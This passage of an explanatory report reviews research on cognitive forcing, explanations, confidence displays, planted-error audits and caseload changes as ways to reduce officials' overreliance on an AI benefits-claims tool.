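Cognitive forcing in decision support usually means having people judge the case before they see the recommendation. Older forms, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine, also interrupt quick judgement.

The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. The others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table treats these three forms of forcing as one group, as the researchers did in their main analysis. A further analysis found no significant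 differences among the three.

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | AI suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI system. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing probably also made them reject some correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, when the system was right, participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

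On those rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. The benefits tool is wrong in 27% of its recommendations to refuse and about 2% of its recommendations to pay. Nobody has shown that the figures carry over from meals to benefits, but if they do, the office should make officials judge first only on flagged claims.

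Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people tended to do worst on wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system most. An office that chose a screen by staff preference might well pick the one that protects claimants least. When Buçinca and colleagues counted fully correct answers, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, although both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

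Newer experiments have produced mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate than those who saw the recommendation first, mainly when it was wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying the advice could reduce overreliance, but people then rejected more correct advice or never looked at it. Their overall performance did not change, which fits the trade-off in the meal experiment.

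Making their own judgment first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the method, describes a study of 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing also failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether 70 physicians did better when they saw an AI system's analysis before or after giving their own. The system was a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Physicians scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Chance could explain the difference between the two orders. But on the final diagnosis and next steps,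 physicians who saw the system's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors, and the system working alone did at least as well as the physicians, so there was little wrong advice that giving their own analysis first could have protected physicians from.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the person first. Physicians who went first typed their diagnoses into the system, and in a sample of cases its supposedly independent analysis then included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A benefits tool should therefore compute its recommendation before it receives the official's view, because otherwise its agreement will be weak evidence that the official is right. Even independent agreement can mislead. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted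 decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If an official and the tool both mistake a loan repayment for income, having judged first may only make the official more confident in the mistake.

Judging first also takes time. Physicians who followed the instructions spent 92 seconds longer on each case when they judged first. The same delay on 25 files would add 38 minutes to an official's day. An office could limit the delay by interrupting people only when they seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making users stop and consider the advice when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their final decisions. But the office would have to find out how much each official trusted the tool at a given moment, which is harder than adding a delay to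 every file.

### Explanations, confidence and softer wording

Explanations are meant to help reviewers notice when a recommendation rests on a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI system's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If a benefits tool gives the dates and amounts of two unexplained deposits, the official only has to check two lines of a bank statement. If it lists the statistical weights of twelve factors instead, the official would have to redo the assessment to find out whether they were reasonable. An explanation that is hard to check can also do harm, because people may take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

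*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether leaving out part of an explanation would make people think harder. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, but full explanations reduced this reliance more. One would expect this when explanations are easy to check, as in the network task, where anyone can add up the lengths along a path.

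Displaying the system's confidence has less support. In one version of the meal experiment, the screen showed the AI system's confidence whenever the system's output was uncertain, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, also lists displaying uncertainty as having no effect, based on one study. Confidence figures can help only if they are lower when the system is wrong. The claimant whose brother repaid a loan had complete and consistent records, so the tool might have reported high confidence.

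In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) got a better result by taking the confidence rating from other models. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and shown a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a traffic light. The rating was based on the average of three language models from different families. Physicians given this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

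The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The light may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may spot such errors more easily than the mistakes language models make unprompted, which they often share. If all the models share a mistake, the light could be green despite the error.

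Designers can also change how strongly the output is worded. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When such a system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. In the benefits office, this would mean replacing "refuse: undeclared income" with "two deposits without a description". Removing recommendations may also deprive officials of some good ones.

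In the field experiment in college admissions, the university presented the score in this softer way, as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. Lee and colleagues randomly varied which of two models' scores officers saw, and the models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21).

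The result rules out a large effect more firmly than a small one. Its 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, and since officers admitted so few people, an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. Officers saw only one score, with no sign that another model had scored the applicant differently, so the experiment did not test whether displaying uncertainty helps. The university also did not try presenting the score as a recommendation, so the softer presentation is only one possible reason why officers did not follow it more closely.

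### Planted errors

None of these remedies measures how many errors an office's own reviewers catch. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. The software records whether the screener reports the item, then tells him it was a test. These tests are needed because real weapons are so rare that the number a screener finds shows little about how many he would miss.

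Experimenters measure detection by planting failures, as Skitka did with twelve. Using this method in a benefits office is only a proposal. The office would take old claims whose correct outcome it had established by investigation, change the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them in with the day's files. It would also have to make sure that these claims triggered no letters or payment changes.

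If each of the 20 officials received five such files a month and together they caught 30 of the 100, the office would estimate its detection rate at 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. The estimate for a single official would still be uncertain by about 12 points after a year.

An official could score perfectly on these files by overriding every recommendation, so the office also needs files with recommendations it knows are correct. If officials wrongly override about 2% of those, the office would need about 750 such files to measure that rate to within one percentage point, or about three per official each month for a year. The eight test files would take each official about two and a half hours a month.

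The tests could improve detection as well as measure it. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people become more watchful for a while after noticing a failure, and planted errors would give officials more failures to notice. But officials might also start to see errors where there are none, which is another reason to include correct recommendations. If staff were disciplined for missing planted errors, they would soon learn to recognise the test files.

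Planted errors measure only how well officials find mistakes that the file reveals. A claimant's file may not contain the evidence that she is eligible, whereas an X-ray picture shows the weapon. To test whether officials would telephone a claimant about an unexplained deposit, the office would need a colleague to answer as the claimant. An agency could use the same files to test reviewers before it adopts a tool, as Green proposes, and could plant them later to see whether detection had declined.

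### Changing the process

An office can also change which cases people see and how much time they have. Research from other settings supports giving people cases where they know something the tool does not, and more weakly supports reducing caseloads. Two other proposals are to have people regularly work without the tool and to have them re-decide a sample of cases blind, but no trials show that either reduces errors.

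Smaller caseloads are meant to give reviewers time to look for contrary evidence, but experiments support this less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues say that people in laboratories anchor on a displayed score under time pressure, citing *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which varied how long people had for each decision. Rosbach and colleagues did not find more frequent reversals among pathology experts under time pressure, but they say they may have recorded too few reversals to detect an effect. Reviewers still need extra time for some checks, such as telephoning a claimant, which can't be done in 20 seconds.

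The benefits office could find the time without hiring anyone. If the software paid the 8,900 unflagged claims without review, each official would have 55 files a month instead of 500, and nearly three hours for each. On the earlier figures, accuracy would also rise, because officials create more errors than they correct when they review unflagged claims.

The office could go further and send officials only the cases where they have information the tool lacks, such as a letter it cannot read or a reply from the claimant. Human review seems worthwhile when reviewers have such information, judging by the radiologists who benefited from patients' histories and the hotline staff who could open the original records. This sorting rule is untested, and it would miss claimants who have important information but have not provided it.

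Officials who handle only suspect or unusual claims may forget what an ordinary one looks like. Regular unaided work is meant to preserve that knowledge, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell, though the cause is uncertain. Unaided work also leads to more errors if the officials' decisions take effect. An official who is right 85% of the time makes 30 mistakes in 200 files, while the tool makes 10.

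In blind re-decision, officials decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation. This avoids those extra mistakes because the office investigates any disagreement before sending a letter. With 200 files a month, each official would spend about three hours in total on ten of them, which would give staff practice and the office a sample of the tool's errors. Blind re-decision can also uncover mistakes that nobody has noticed, unlike planted errors, which test reviewers on mistakes the office already knows about.

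Choosing the files at random also lets the office measure deference. On the earlier figures, officials who see the flag refuse 90% of flagged claims, while officials who are right 85% of the time and do not see it would refuse about 66%. Because chance determines which files lose their flag, the flag must cause any difference beyond sampling error. Only about 22 of each month's 200 files would be flagged claims, so the office would need to collect results for several months or draw more files from that group. Lee and colleagues' experiment during a real admissions cycle shows that an institution can randomly vary what its reviewers see during ordinary work.

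Neither the tool nor an official working from the same records would discover that the two deposits were a brother's repayment. They would agree on refusal, so the office would have no disagreement to investigate. To find such errors, it would have to telephone some of the claimants in the sample even when the two answers matched.
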